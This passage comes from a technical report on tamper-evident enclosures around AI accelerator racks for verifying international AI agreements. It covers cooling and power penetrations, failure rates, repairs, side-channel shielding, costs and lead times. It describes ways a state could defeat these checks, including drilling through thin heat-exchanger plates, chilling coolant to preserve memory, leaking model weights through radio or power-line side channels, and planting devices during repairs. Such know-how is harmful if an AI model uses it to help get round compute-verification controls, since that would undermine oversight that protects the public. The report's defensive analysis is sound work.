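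Engineers have built enclosures that remove heat through the wall, but on a much smaller scale. Meggitt Defense's *Advanced Thermal Enclosure Assembly* describes one for ground combat vehicles. Liquid flowing through its side walls removes 1 to 5 kilowatts from 11 circuit cards. A Vera Rubin rack gives off at least 45 times as much heat. A heat exchanger would also need its own tamper protection, because an attacker could enter its outer channels and cut through a plate less than a millimetre thick. If the inner loop ran at a different pressure from the outer one, a pressure sensor could detect the hole.

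### Power bars and optical fibres

Power needs less open space than cooling because a solid conductor fills most of the hole it passes through. The conductors can still be bulky. At 50 volts, a 227-kilowatt rack draws about 4,500 amperes. Carrying that current at 2 amperes per square millimetre takes a copper bar with a cross-section of about 23 square centimetres, and another for the return current.

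Delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, so the conductors can be smaller. The heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current. Chu and colleagues point out that 96 amperes at 50 volts therefore waste only about a seventeenth as much power as 400 amperes at 12 volts. If the rack's power shelves were inside the enclosure, the enclosure could take in alternating current at 415 volts, a common three-phase supply. Each conductor would then carry about 320 amperes and could be about as thick as a finger. But the shelves would add heat inside the enclosure, about 7 kilowatts if they wasted 3 percent of the power.

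The weak point is the insulation around each conductor, where an attacker could drill without hitting copper. A coprocessor's thin, flat cable can exit between overlapping folds of its mesh, but a rigid copper bar cannot bend like that. A second guarded wall behind the entry point might help, though it would take up more space.

The Prover also controls the power supply and could deliberately disturb the voltage. Filters and voltage converters inside the wall would smooth out much of the disturbance. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI data centres, already calls for power conditioning and for shielded rack enclosures that meet a US National Security Agency specification. Such shielding contains radio signals but does not detect drilling. A designer could add tamper sensors to it.

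Optical cables need the least space. Each Vera Rubin compute tray has eight sockets for 800-gigabit network transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light, so a rack of 18 trays has 144 sockets. If each connection uses eight glass fibres, the rack needs 1,152 fibres. Each fibre is about a quarter of a millimetre thick with its coating. Packed tightly, they would all fit through a hole about a centimetre across, although ordinary jackets and connectors take up much more room. Glass does not conduct electricity, so it does not bring outside radio signals into the enclosure as a copper cable can.

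To use such a small hole, the designer has to put the transceivers inside the enclosure, where they add heat. Copper cables would work poorly for long connections because fast electrical signals weaken quickly with distance. Encryption can protect the data in the fibres outside the enclosure.

The fastest links between racks are harder to protect because encrypting them is expensive. Designers could instead guard the cables, so that two enclosures work as one. Götte and Scheuermann cite a 1988 patent for a cable inside a tube of pressurised gas, where a leak reveals tampering. They also describe an electronic seal that monitors a cable for interference. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses this seal to monitor nuclear material, so the idea works in practice, but the seal was not designed for thousands of optical fibres between AI racks.

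### Heat, flow and vibration

Cooling also changes what the tamper sensors measure. A steel rack 2.2 metres tall grows by about 0.7 millimetres when it warms by 25 degrees, not much less than the thickness of the needle used in the anti-tamper radio's server test. Sensors must tolerate such changes and still detect an attack. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a "dilemma" for walls that derive a key from their own capacitance.

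Water absorbs radio waves by an amount that depends on its temperature, so flowing coolant could disturb a radio sensor. Metal pipes would hide the water from the sensor, but rubber or plastic hoses would not. Petrie and Aarne also want enclosures to work with a possible future cooling method in which the coolant boils on the chip. The constantly changing bubbles would make any exposed hose a worse source of noise.

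A closed inner loop puts a pump inside the wall, even if the trays have no fans. Pumps make pipes and panels vibrate, and Shaygan Tabar and colleagues list vibration among the ordinary changes that shift radio readings. The design that best keeps tools out may therefore need sensors that tolerate more vibration.

The Prover can exploit all of this because it controls the workload and the coolant supply. It could repeatedly change the coolant's temperature and drill while the readings were unsettled. If coolant pipes pass through the wall, it could also send in a much colder liquid to preserve data in the memory chips. The enclosure itself should therefore measure the incoming coolant's temperature and flow, and switch off the accelerators if either leaves an agreed range.

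The enclosure would have to act quickly if the coolant stopped flowing. A 227-kilowatt rack would warm 50 litres of coolant inside the enclosure by about one degree a second. Switching off the accelerators protects them from overheating and leaves them usable. If the enclosure instead treated the rising temperature as proof of an attack and permanently disabled the hardware, the Prover could lose every accelerator in the rack because of a burst pipe elsewhere in the building.

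## Repairs inside a sealed server or rack

In a fleet of tens of thousands of accelerators, something breaks almost every day. In an ordinary data centre, a technician just replaces the faulty tray, but in a sealed rack they first have to open the enclosure that keeps the Prover away from the hardware. While it is open, someone could alter a part, attach a probe or take an accelerator away.

The need for repairs is the main argument against large enclosures. Petrie and Aarne point out that the more accelerators an enclosure holds, the more likely it is that one will need maintenance, and they would prefer never to reopen an enclosure. Keeping it closed would be practical only if serious faults were extremely rary, or if the machine could keep working without its broken parts.

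### Restarts and replacements

Many faults can be fixed without opening the machine. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Over 855 days, its 848 A40 and A100 accelerators, which are older than the H100, logged 63,253 errors, or about 32 per accelerator per year. But one accelerator with bad memory produced more than half of them. Staff usually cleared other faults by resetting the accelerator or restarting its server. One restart took 23 hours because staff had to let other jobs on the server finish first.

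Signs of permanent damage were much rarer. The three most serious kinds of memory fault affected six, four and four accelerators, so at most 14 of the 848 had one, or about 0.7 percent a year. Cui and colleagues do not say how many accelerators the staff replaced, and other faults, such as a loose connection, can also need a technician. Newer accelerators may do worse. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), an H100 has memory errors about 3.2 times as often as an A100.

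An operator can restart a sealed machine over the network, but the Verifier must be able to tell a restart from a break-in. Harack and colleagues warn that AI chips often develop faults or fail completely, so losing contact with one is not reliable evidence of tampering. The tamper sensors should therefore have their own processor and power supply, so they can keep sending signed reports while the accelerators are down.

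Reports from AI developers can make repairs look rarer than they are. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 99 failures in one large training deployment, 89 of which were resolved automatically. This means that software resumed the work, which it can do by moving a job to healthy machines. Someone may still have had to repair the faulty machine.

### The failure rate of accelerators

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 47 were planned. It attributes 148 of the other 419 to faulty accelerators and 72 to the memory in their packages. The rate of these faults per accelerator per year is

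λ = (148 + 72) / (16,000 × 54/365) ≈ 0.09

The table gives the 148 faulty accelerators as 30.1 percent of the unexpected interruptions, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3 percent. The mistake is probably in the percentage, because the counts add up to 419 while the percentages add up to only about 95. *Morphlux* (2025), a paper on networks for AI accelerators, repeats the 30 percent figure. The error makes little difference here, since a count that matched the printed percentage would still give a rate of about 0.08.

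The rate of 0.09 is probably an upper bound on how often an accelerator needs replacing, because it counts interruptions to training. A restart may have cleared some of the faults, and one bad machine can interrupt training many times. In a later Meta run on about 32,000 accelerators, seven machines caused 37 interruptions through wrong calculations (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*).

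New hardware also tends to fail more often. Most of the serious memory faults on Delta appeared while staff were still testing the system, and according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), training on a brand-new cluster made faulty accelerators more likely. Before sealing each rack, a manufacturer could run it at full load for several weeks and replace any accelerators that failed.

The later Meta run had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Accelerators and their memory caused about 30 percent of them. With eight accelerators per server, the usual number for this generation, that comes to about 0.03 faults per accelerator per year, a third of the Llama 3 rate. The category "PCIe device" also covers some accelerator faults, and including every fault in it would raise the rate to about 0.05.

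However, Salpekar and colleagues also report that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators has a failure every 18 minutes, which implies almost three times as many interruptions per accelerator as in the run on 32,000. If accelerators and their memory caused the same share of interruptions, their failure rate would again be about 0.09.

Measured rates for the newer racks are harder to find. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* relays a Financial Times report of leaks and faulty connections between chips in the first NVL72 racks. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) also describes unreliability and backplane downtime. A faulty backplane is especially hard to repair in a sealed rack because a technician must open the wall to reach it. NVIDIA may since have fixed some of these early problems.

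### How long a sealed machine lasts without a fault

The Poisson model is a simple way to estimate how often a sealed machine would need repair. It assumes that faults happen independently and at a constant rate. The chance that *n* accelerators go *T* years without a fault is then

*P* = exp(−λ*nT*)

At a rate of 0.09 faults per accelerator per year, λ*nT* for a tray of four accelerators is 0.36 after one year, so the tray has about a 70 percent chance of having no fault in that time. For a rack of 72, λ*nT* is 6.48 and the chance of having no fault is about 1 in 650. Half of such racks would have their first fault within 39 days.

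If nobody repairs the rack, each accelerator has a 1 − exp(−λ*T*) chance of failing within *T* years, where λ is the annual failure rate. At a rate of 0.09, an expected 36 percent fail within five years, or about 26 of the 72 accelerators. The table also shows results for a rate of 0.03, from Meta's later run, and for 0.01, which would apply if only a third of the faults in that run needed a new part.

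| Faults per accelerator per year | Tray of 4 with no fault in a year | Rack of 72 with no fault in a year | Accelerators lost from the rack in five years | Average capacity lost over the five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 70% | 0.2% | 26 | 20% |
| 0.03 | 89% | 12% | 10 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 49% | 3 to 4 | 2.5% |

Even at the lowest failure rate, about half of all racks would have at least one faulty accelerator within a year. A rack that needs every accelerator to work therefore cannot stay sealed for long, but one that can tolerate a few failed accelerators might.

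The model leaves out the rack's other parts. During the Llama 3 run, faults in network cards, drives, power supplies, processors and other server parts caused 21 interruptions. At the same rate, a rack of 72 accelerators would have about two such faults every three years. Real faults are also not fully independent, because a power surge or a bad production batch can affect many accelerators at once. The average loss might be the same, but some racks would lose much more than the table suggests.

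### Spare accelerators inside the wall

Petrie and Aarne suggest putting more accelerators in the enclosure than the owner needs, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory. If each accelerator has a failure rate of 0.03 per year, the owner of an enclosure with 72 accelerators would have to keep 15 in reserve to be 95 percent sure of having enough working ones after five years. The owner would need seven spares at a rate of 0.01 and 33 at a rate of 0.09.

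Data-centre operators already keep spares, but they can repair broken machines and return them to the pool. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports keeping four backup servers for the 60 used in training, and having hardware problems almost every week. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large job would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover servers temporarily out of service. Spares in a sealed rack would also have to cover permanent losses.

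Instead of keeping spares idle, the owner could use every accelerator from the start and accept a gradual loss of capacity. At an annual failure rate of 0.03, the rack would lose an average of 7 percent of its capacity over five years, which is more than the 5 percent added cost that Petrie and Aarne think developers might accept under a regulation. *FailSafe* (2025) describes software that lets a server keep running a finished model after some of its accelerators fail. Most training systems, however, stop when any accelerator fails. Salpekar and colleagues split a training run into large groups of accelerators so that the other groups can continue while one recovers.

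Spares are easiest to use in a rack with central switches. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes the GB300 NVL72, a later version of the same rack, in which each accelerator has 18 NVLink ports, one for each of the 18 switch chips. Any accelerator can therefore take over from any other. If a switch chip failed and the software could route data around it, each accelerator would lose only about 6 percent of its NVLink capacity.

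Google's TPUs are harder to replace in this way because Google connects them in a grid, where each one also passes data between its neighbours. When a TPU fails during a job that spans several racks, Google moves the work on that TPU's rack to another rack, according to *Morphlux*. If nobody could open the affected rack, one failed TPU might keep all the others in that rack out of the largest jobs.

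Spares need no labour after the rack is sealed and give an attacker no opening to exploit. But they are working accelerators, so any limit on computation should count all 72. Spares also don't help with a coolant leak. NVIDIA builds leak detectors into its racks, but someone still has to open the rack to fix the leak.

Harack and colleagues suggest planning for a certain rate of malfunctions in the sealed shipping containers that would hide a military's computers. Each repair would otherwise require a trip back to the joint inspection facility.

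### Parts that can stay outside

Another way to avoid opening the enclosure is to place outside its wall the parts that often fail. NVIDIA's guide to the NVL72 shows power shelves and management-network switches as separate units in the rack, so a designer could leave both outside. Ordinary technicians could then replace them at any time, and the rack would lose very little capacity.

However, this would prevent only a small share of faults. Network switches and cables, drives and power supplies together caused about 10 percent of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run, while accelerators and their memory caused more than half. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reproduces ByteDance figures in which memory errors are the largest category, at 38.9 percent of failures in a fleet of more than 10,000 accelerators. This memory is inside the accelerator's package, so it cannot be moved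 out of the enclosure. Most NVLink faults in the *Beam Model Technical Report* came from faulty switches inside the rack, but leaving those switches outside the enclosure would expose the fastest links.

Network links fail less often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057 percent of the links between network cards and their nearest switches failed each month. At that rate, a rack with 72 such links would have about one failure every two years. Technicians could easily replace a cable or an outside switch. It is harder to decide where to put the transceivers, because keeping them inside takes less space in the wall but makes them harder to replace.

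Every part left outside the enclosure also gives the Prover something to manipulate. For example, the Prover could copy an outside storage drive and later restore the old contents to erase a record of what the machine did in between. Encryption would not prevent this, because the old data would still be genuine. The checking processor would need to keep a counter inside the enclosure that shows which version of the data is the latest.

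### Swapping sealed trays

If each tray has its own enclosure, a technician can replace a broken tray without opening any enclosure. RDP, an Indian hardware vendor, says the cooling pipes have quick-disconnect fittings, so the technician does not have to drain the coolant. It also says that the trays weigh 30 to 60 kilograms and need lifting equipment, and that someone has to check for leaks after each swap. Vera Rubin's cable-free trays should make the job easier.

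The capacity lost depends mainly on how quickly a replacement arrives. RDP warns that a four-hour repair can become a two-week outage if the new tray has to clear customs. At 0.03 swaps per accelerator per year, a rack of 72 accelerators would need about two swaps a year. If each swap took four accelerators out of use for two weeks, the rack would lose about 0.5 percent of its capacity. At a rate of 0.09, it would lose 1.4 percent. Keeping sealed spare trays at the data centre would reduce these losses to almost nothing.

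Encrypting the NVLink traffic between trays has the larger overhead, roughly 3.4 percent of computing capacity. That is less than the 7 percent that an unrepaired rack loses on average at a failure rate of 0.03, but at 0.01 the unrepaired rack would lose less. The choice between encrypting the traffic and leaving the rack unrepaired therefore depends on the failure rate, which nobody has published for the newer racks.

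The technicians could all work for the Prover, since they would never have access to the inside of a tray. But removing a tray exposes the connectors at the back of the rack, where someone could insert a device to record or alter traffic. The encryption would have to protect the traffic from such a device.

Broken trays would then go to a facility where both sides could open them. One failed accelerator would put the three working ones in its tray out of service, at least until the repair. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA's board design for the GB300 rules out replacing individual accelerators, so the facility might have to replace both accelerators on the board.

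A Prover could claim that a working tray was broken and spend weeks attacking it on the way to the facility. The tray's sensors would therefore need battery power for the whole journey, and the Verifier would have to set a deadline for the tray to arrive.

### Opening a rack with an inspector present

The remaining option is to repair the rack in place while the Verifier's inspector watches. Harack and colleagues consider repairs inside a pod a risk to verification unless an inspector oversees them, and say the effect on efficiency still needs study.

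A rough estimate suggests that the number of inspectors would be manageable. Suppose a state has 100,000 accelerators in about 1,400 racks, and each visit takes two inspectors one day. At 0.03 faults per accelerator per year, repairing every accelerator fault immediately would take 3,000 visits a year. That would require about 30 inspectors, each working 200 days a year on site, or about 90 inspectors if the fault rate were 0.09. Faults in other parts would add more visits, as would false alarms that erased a rack's keys.

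Opening each rack only once a year would require 14 inspectors at any failure rate. Broken accelerators would wait an average of six months for repair, which would reduce capacity by about 1.5 percent at a failure rate of 0.03 and 4.4 percent at 0.09. Fewer openings would also give the Prover fewer chances to tamper. Combining a few spares with one visit a year therefore looks much more practical than permanently sealing the rack or visiting for every fault.

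Before opening the rack, the operator would have to shut it down and erase its keys and any sensitive data. The inspector would look for signs of an earlier break-in and compare the accelerators' signed identities with the inventory. The inspector could choose each replacement part at random from a large stock that both sides had examined, making it harder for the Prover to plant an altered one. The Prover's staff would watch the inspector just as closely, since either side could commit sabotage during the repair.

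Resealing the enclosure after a repair means replacing a broken tamper mesh and any key derived from it. With a radio sensor, the case can be reused, but the sensor needs a new reference measurement because the parts inside have changed. Taking it is risky for the Verifier, because the new reference will include any device the Prover managed to hide in the rack during the repair, and the sensor will then treat that device as normal.

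Parts that leave the rack also need watching. If 3% of accelerators failed each year, a fleet of 100,000 would produce about 3,000 faulty ones annually, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. Many might still work after a reset or with part of their memory switched off, so a Prover that kept them could gradually build a secret cluster. Inspectors could require the operator to crush each one in front of them, but then the manufacturer couldn't examine it to find out why it failed.

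## Cost and time to deploy

Nearly every published figure for the cost of enclosing AI hardware is an estimate or a guess, usually by someone proposing a design that has not been built. The costs come from developing the enclosure, buying materials for each rack, employing staff to guard and inspect it, and losing computing capacity. The most detailed estimate of materials is for an enclosure that stops signals leaking out of a data centre, which is easier than detecting a break-in.

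### A retrofit against leaking signals

Network taps record or fingerprint the traffic on a data centre's optical cables. Even if the Verifier installs them, the Prover could run a forbidden workload and send the results out by another route, called a side channel, such as radio waves or vibrations in a pipe. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines how to close these routes in existing data centres. It is based on a three-week study, and no one has yet built a prototype of its example design.

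Some side channels are fast. MIRI cites experiments that sent 100,000 bits a second through a concrete wall using only the radio waves from ordinary memory chips, and 17 million bits a second through 6 centimetres of steel using sound. The design does not try to stop every leak. Its aim is to keep each rack or group of racks to a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, copying out a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each would take

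70 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 8 / 5,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds

or about three and a half years. The Prover could send a different part of the model from each group of racks. With 175 groups leaking at that rate, the copy would take about a week, but the Prover would need a hidden transmitter in every group, and inspectors would have to find only one.

The most that a channel can carry is

*C* = *B* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *S*/*N*)

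where *B* is the range of frequencies available, *S* is the strength of the signal and *N* is the strength of the noise. The Verifier can weaken the signal with metal and add noise with a jammer. To limit a channel 1 gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

MIRI's example puts eight NVL72 racks in a sheet-metal enclosure with doors for maintenance. Cables, coolant and air pass through ducts with at least two right-angled bends, and more metal sheets separate the racks. Jammers inside produce radio noise, while an antenna detects unexpected signals. The Verifier generates the noise, so it can subtract it from the antenna's readings. It can also switch the jammer off too briefly for the Prover to react. Shielding that meets the US National Security Agency's specification blocks radio very well, but that would be hard to maintain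 with so many openings for air, power and cables. The sheet-metal enclosure is cheaper but leaks more, so it relies on jamming to make up the difference.

Power cables need their own protection because a filter has to let the mains supply through, and slow signals can pass with it. MIRI calculates that each cable could still carry 10,000 to 67,000 bits a second, or up to 4.3 million for the 64 cables of one group. Adding noise to the cables could cut this to tens of bits a second each. At 50 bits a second each, the 64 cables would leak 3,200 bits a second in total, which is within the target.

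The design leaves air between the racks and puts vibration dampers under them to block sound. The coolant falls through open air inside a tank, which breaks the column of water that would otherwise carry sound. A tempered glass plate under each rack shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel.

Unannounced inspections back up all of this. Inspectors look for hidden antennas and optical fibres, X-ray parts to compare them with a known good example, and sometimes take a rack apart completely.

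### The price of the materials

MIRI estimates that enclosure materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or roughly $4,400 to $19,000 a rack. At an assumed price of $4 million a rack, they would add 0.1 to 0.5 percent to the cost. The estimate is a work in progress and assumes mass production for AI data centres worldwide.

The metal costs very little. MIRI estimates $310 to $445 for the raw steel in 68 square metres of panels. Power filters probably cost the most, perhaps along with the jamming and listening equipment. The cost range is wide because manufacturers now make these filters mostly by hand and to order. MIRI's low estimate is twice the cost of a filter's main components, to allow for assembly and testing.

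Guards, inspections and destroyed racks would add to the cost. Another possible expense is converting the Prover's optical signals to electrical ones and back at the wall, which would remove anything hidden in the light. A group of racks that only runs finished models would need a handful of transceivers for this, but one used for training would need hundreds. For example, 400 transceivers at $500 each would cost $200,000, more than MIRI's highest estimate for all the materials.

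The network taps are a separate project. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. The Prover would also have to store the traffic so that it could later show what the fingerprints represent. For 100,000 H100-generation accelerators serving customers, they calculate up to 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fill about 45,000 hard drives. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost. The storage estimate is deliberately high because it assumes a very wasteful data format and no compression.

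### Why tamper response costs more

MIRI's enclosure only has to weaken signals, so it can have doors and ordinary metal walls, whereas a tamper-responding enclosure has to detect a hole anywhere in its surface. Covering 68 square metres with a mesh whose tracks are 0.3 millimetres apart would take about 230 kilometres of conductor, compared with about 3 kilometres for a single server. This kind of enclosure also needs backup power, a way to erase keys or disable all the accelerators, and long tests to show that false alarms are rare.

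An anti-tamper radio would avoid the need for a mesh, and its chips cost only a few dollars. However, MIRI's jammers would fill the enclosure with the kind of interference that sets off the radio. To use both, a designer would have to make the radio subtract the noise or take measurements only while the jammers were off.

MIRI can leave out tamper response because it assumes that a state violating the agreement would try to hide it. A state that violated it openly could just unlock the doors. Neither MIRI nor Petrie and Aarne give a price for a tamper-responding rack.

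### The flexHEG roadmap

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a tamper-evident enclosure for AI accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years to develop and would be ready to deploy within one to three years. The team would mostly adapt existing methods, such as seals, locks and cameras. It would also work out how to allow repairs without giving the Prover cover for tampering, and ideally have outsiders try to defeat the enclosure.

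The enclosure would be one of four projects in a programme costing $10 million to $100 million. The others are the guarantee processor, a system for recording what the accelerators compute, and software that checks those records against the rules. The estimates for all four add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, so the enclosure is at most about a tenth of the work. At a guessed $300,000 per person-year, the enclosure would cost $600,000 to $3 million to develop.

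These figures do not cover an enclosure that could stop an openly hostile state. Petrie and Aarne suggest a separate project for that if a promising approach emerges, but give no budget or deadline. They say governments with access to classified research may be better able to judge whether such an enclosure is feasible. They also expect companies to develop tamper-resistant hardware to protect their model weights, though a company protecting its own models has no reason to make an enclosure that resists tampering by the company itself.

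An essay from IFP, an American think tank, proposes a more ambitious programme costing about $30 million over three years. It would build a prototype guarantee processor with an enclosure that erases secrets and disables the chip when it detects tampering. The prototype would have to work in realistic conditions, but industry would still have to turn it into a product. The essay's author also worked on the flexHEG reports, so the essay is not an independent check on the reports' estimates.

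### Staff and lost capacity

Staff and idle accelerators could easily cost more than the shielding. The table shows rough costs over four years for 100,000 accelerators in about 1,400 racks, hardware that would cost $5.6 billion at MIRI's assumed price. The assumed staff costs are $150,000 a year per guard and $250,000 per inspector, with five people needed to keep one guard post staffed day and night.

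| Cost | Amount | Share of the racks' price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development, if this fleet paid for all of it | $10–100 million | 0.2–1.8% | Estimated by Petrie and Aarne |
| Materials for MIRI's shielding | $6–26 million | 0.1–0.5% | Estimated by MIRI |
| Guards at 20 posts | $60 million | 1.1% | Guessed |
| 14 inspectors, enough to open each rack once a year | $14 million | 0.25% | Estimated workload, guessed pay |
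| Taking apart 10 racks, once | $40 million | 0.7% | Estimated from MIRI's rack price |
| Capacity lost while faulty accelerators wait for yearly repairs | $84 million | 1.5% | Calculated from faults measured in a Meta training run |

The last row applies only to racks that stay sealed between visits. Leaving them unrepaired and relying on spares would cost more. MIRI's enclosure has doors, so technicians could repair its racks sooner, but someone would have to watch them work.

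Destructive inspection is expensive relative to its chance of finding an altered rack. If the Prover has altered 1 percent of the fleet, taking apart ten randomly chosen racks gives about a 10 percent chance of finding an altered one. The chance reaches 95 percent only if the Prover has altered about a quarter of the fleet. Inspectors could examine many more parts for the same money by destroying only cheap components where someone could hide a transmitter.

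Using the top of each range, the costs in the table add up to about 6 percent of the racks' price, not counting the network taps or the materials for a tamper-responding enclosure. That is slightly more than the 5 percent Petrie and Aarne think developers might accept under a regulation. They guess that 20 percent might be acceptable with high-level support, which a treaty to prevent a disaster might have.

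### Lead times for chips and enclosures

Building the protection into new chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, followed by about 4 years for wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs and the rest for older accelerators to stop being useful for the most advanced models. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Aarne worked on both.

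Much of the deployment time is spent waiting for new chips to outnumber old ones. Petrie and Aarne cite Epoch AI research showing that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, chips sold before the change would provide less than 4 percent of the total after four years, though a state could keep using them.

An enclosure avoids this wait because it fits around existing accelerators. Nobody has to redesign the die, book time in a chip factory or persuade the manufacturer to sign new firmware. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne later estimated that deploying a complete system would take two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. Otherwise,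 deployment would have to wait for accelerator designers to build the system into new products.

MIRI suggests that in an emergency, data centres could start by defending against the side channels that need no hidden equipment, mainly radio emissions from standard parts and signals in power cables. They could add the other defences later, as factories produced more filters.

The disadvantage of building an enclosure around a finished rack is that rack designs keep changing. NVIDIA planned to ship the Vera Rubin NVL72 about two years after the first NVL72, so a three-year enclosure project could finish after its rack was out of date. A more powerful rack needs larger power filters and coolant pipes, and a radio sensor would have to be retested for false alarms. A denser rack, or one with fast links to its neighbours, could require a different secure boundary.

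A metal room around eight racks should be easier to reuse, since its design depends mainly on the racks' outside dimensions, power and cooling. Designers could also keep the sensors and alarm circuits in a standard module and change only the wall and its openings.

### Designs and funding in 2026

The designs by MIRI and by Cankaya and colleagues date from spring 2026 and still need prototypes. MIRI expects that states would want to build and attack its design themselves before relying on it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a related retrofit that could in principle use off-the-shelf parts, and calls for critics to look for flaws on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory. This retrofit and the network taps both depend on guards or other physical monitoring of the site.

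Investors already put much more money into security chips than these projects would need. Axiado, which makes security chips for server boards, raised more than $100 million in one funding round, according to Latham's *The Growth Rocketship* (2026), a podcast from the law firm that represented Axiado. That is more than the most expensive version of the flexHEG programme would cost. Data-centre owners want the protection against cyberattacks that Axiado sells, but an enclosure that keeps owners out of their own machines has few obvious buyers until a treaty or regulation requires it.

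The speaker at BSides Las Vegas in 2025 who described destroying accelerators called the method suitable for immediate deployment, although several of the arrangements tested had failed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that proven technologies are enough to build data centres that protect finished models from the most capable states. These would be new buildings with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the plan does not help with racks already in use. It also protects the models only from outside attackers, not from the state that owns the building.

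## How much harder enclosures make a state's attack

The argument for using enclosures in a treaty is that they keep states from getting at the chips, whose built-in protection states can defeat if they have access. Breaching an enclosure would be harder than attacking the chip, or more likely to alert the Verifier. On this argument, enclosures suit treaties better than chip-level protection, which usually only has to make smuggling unprofitable.

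The evidence best supports the claim that states can defeat a chip's protection. The claim about cost has the least support, because opening one rack can give an attacker 72 accelerators and nobody has published what that would cost.

### Attacks on a chip's own protection

Attackers far weaker than a state have broken chip security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a graduate student with a laptop who in 2020 defeated Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component that stores keys, despite its high security certification. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. One hardware-security expert consulted for the paper said the security community had broken every dedicated security module it had got hold of. Other experts said that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories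 to attack their products.

Some products have become more secure. In the early 2010s people often bypassed secure boot on iPhones, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. That success depends on owners installing updates, and a state that has found a way into its own accelerators has no reason to install an update that would block it.

These cases make it very likely that a state could break the protection on one accelerator, but they don't show that it could do so on thousands. Ansari's view that physical attacks don't scale is still untested. The paper that lists these failures also says that existing on-chip features may turn out to be secure enough.

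The attack on Intel's module also points to a gap in the argument for enclosures. The student used software to time the module's responses, so an enclosure around the machine would have made no difference.

### Attacks that a wall can stop

How much an enclosure helps depends on the kind of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What an enclosure changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a firmware flaw | Skilled programmers and ordinary computers | Little, unless the checking processor blocks the harmful commands |
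| Disturbing the chip's voltage | Electronic bench equipment | Keeps equipment away from the chip, but the power supply outside still needs filtering |
| Reading secrets from power use or emissions | Measuring equipment and analysts | Keeps probes away and weakens the signals outside |
| Altering circuits on the die | A focused ion beam, specialists and spare chips | Forces the attacker to open the wall first |
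| Planting a backdoor in the design or factory | Access to designers or production | Nothing, if the backdoor is already inside |
| Stealing a key that authorises updates | A spy, or access to the organisation that holds the key | Nothing |

An enclosure therefore works best against attackers who need to put equipment close to the chip. Ansari thinks that small security blocks scattered across the die would each have little room for circuits that resist voltage faults and hide power consumption, whereas an enclosure lets designers concentrate their defences in one strong perimeter. But he also points out that a single guarantee processor inside that perimeter is a single point of failure.

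An enclosure blocks access only until someone breaches it, and it does not protect accelerators that the Prover diverted before sealing. It gives the attacker an extra task that could go wrong. The added work and risk must be large enough to make up for the number of accelerators that one breach would expose.

### The cost of each freed accelerator

Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG to withstand tampering even by states. But in their engineering study, Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best secure enclosures, though they judge from the public evidence that this would be very difficult. They find the cost per device hard to estimate. IBM and Private Machines publish little about how their enclosures sense tampering, which makes it hard for outsiders to work out what an attack would cost. Petrie and Aarne also mention rumours of private US government projects with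 more advanced defences, so some states may know much more than the public literature shows.

A simple model shows what the missing cost depends on. Suppose each enclosure holds *n* accelerators, each attempt to open one costs *m*, and an attempt succeeds with probability *p*. A failure destroys all the accelerators inside, each worth *v* to the state. The average cost of each freed accelerator is then

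cost = *m* / (*pn*) + *v*(1 − *p*) / *p*

The first term is the cost of the attempts, divided among the accelerators they free. The second is the value of the accelerators that failed attempts destroy. The state must also pay for research to develop a method, which costs less per accelerator as the state frees more of them.

The figures below are invented and leave out research. They assume that each accelerator is worth $40,000.

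| Target | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per freed accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | $20,000 | 90% | $27,000 |
| Rack of 72 | $500,000 | 50% | $54,000 |
| Rack of 72 | $500,000 | 70% | $27,000 |
| Rack of 72 | $500,000 | 90% | $12,000 |

In this example, opening a rack costs 25 times as much as attacking a chip, but the rack is still the cheaper target if the attacker succeeds more than about 70 percent of the time. If attempts on racks and chips succeed equally often, a rack raises the cost of freeing each accelerator only if an attempt on it costs more than 72 times as much as an attempt on a chip, which is $1.44 million here.

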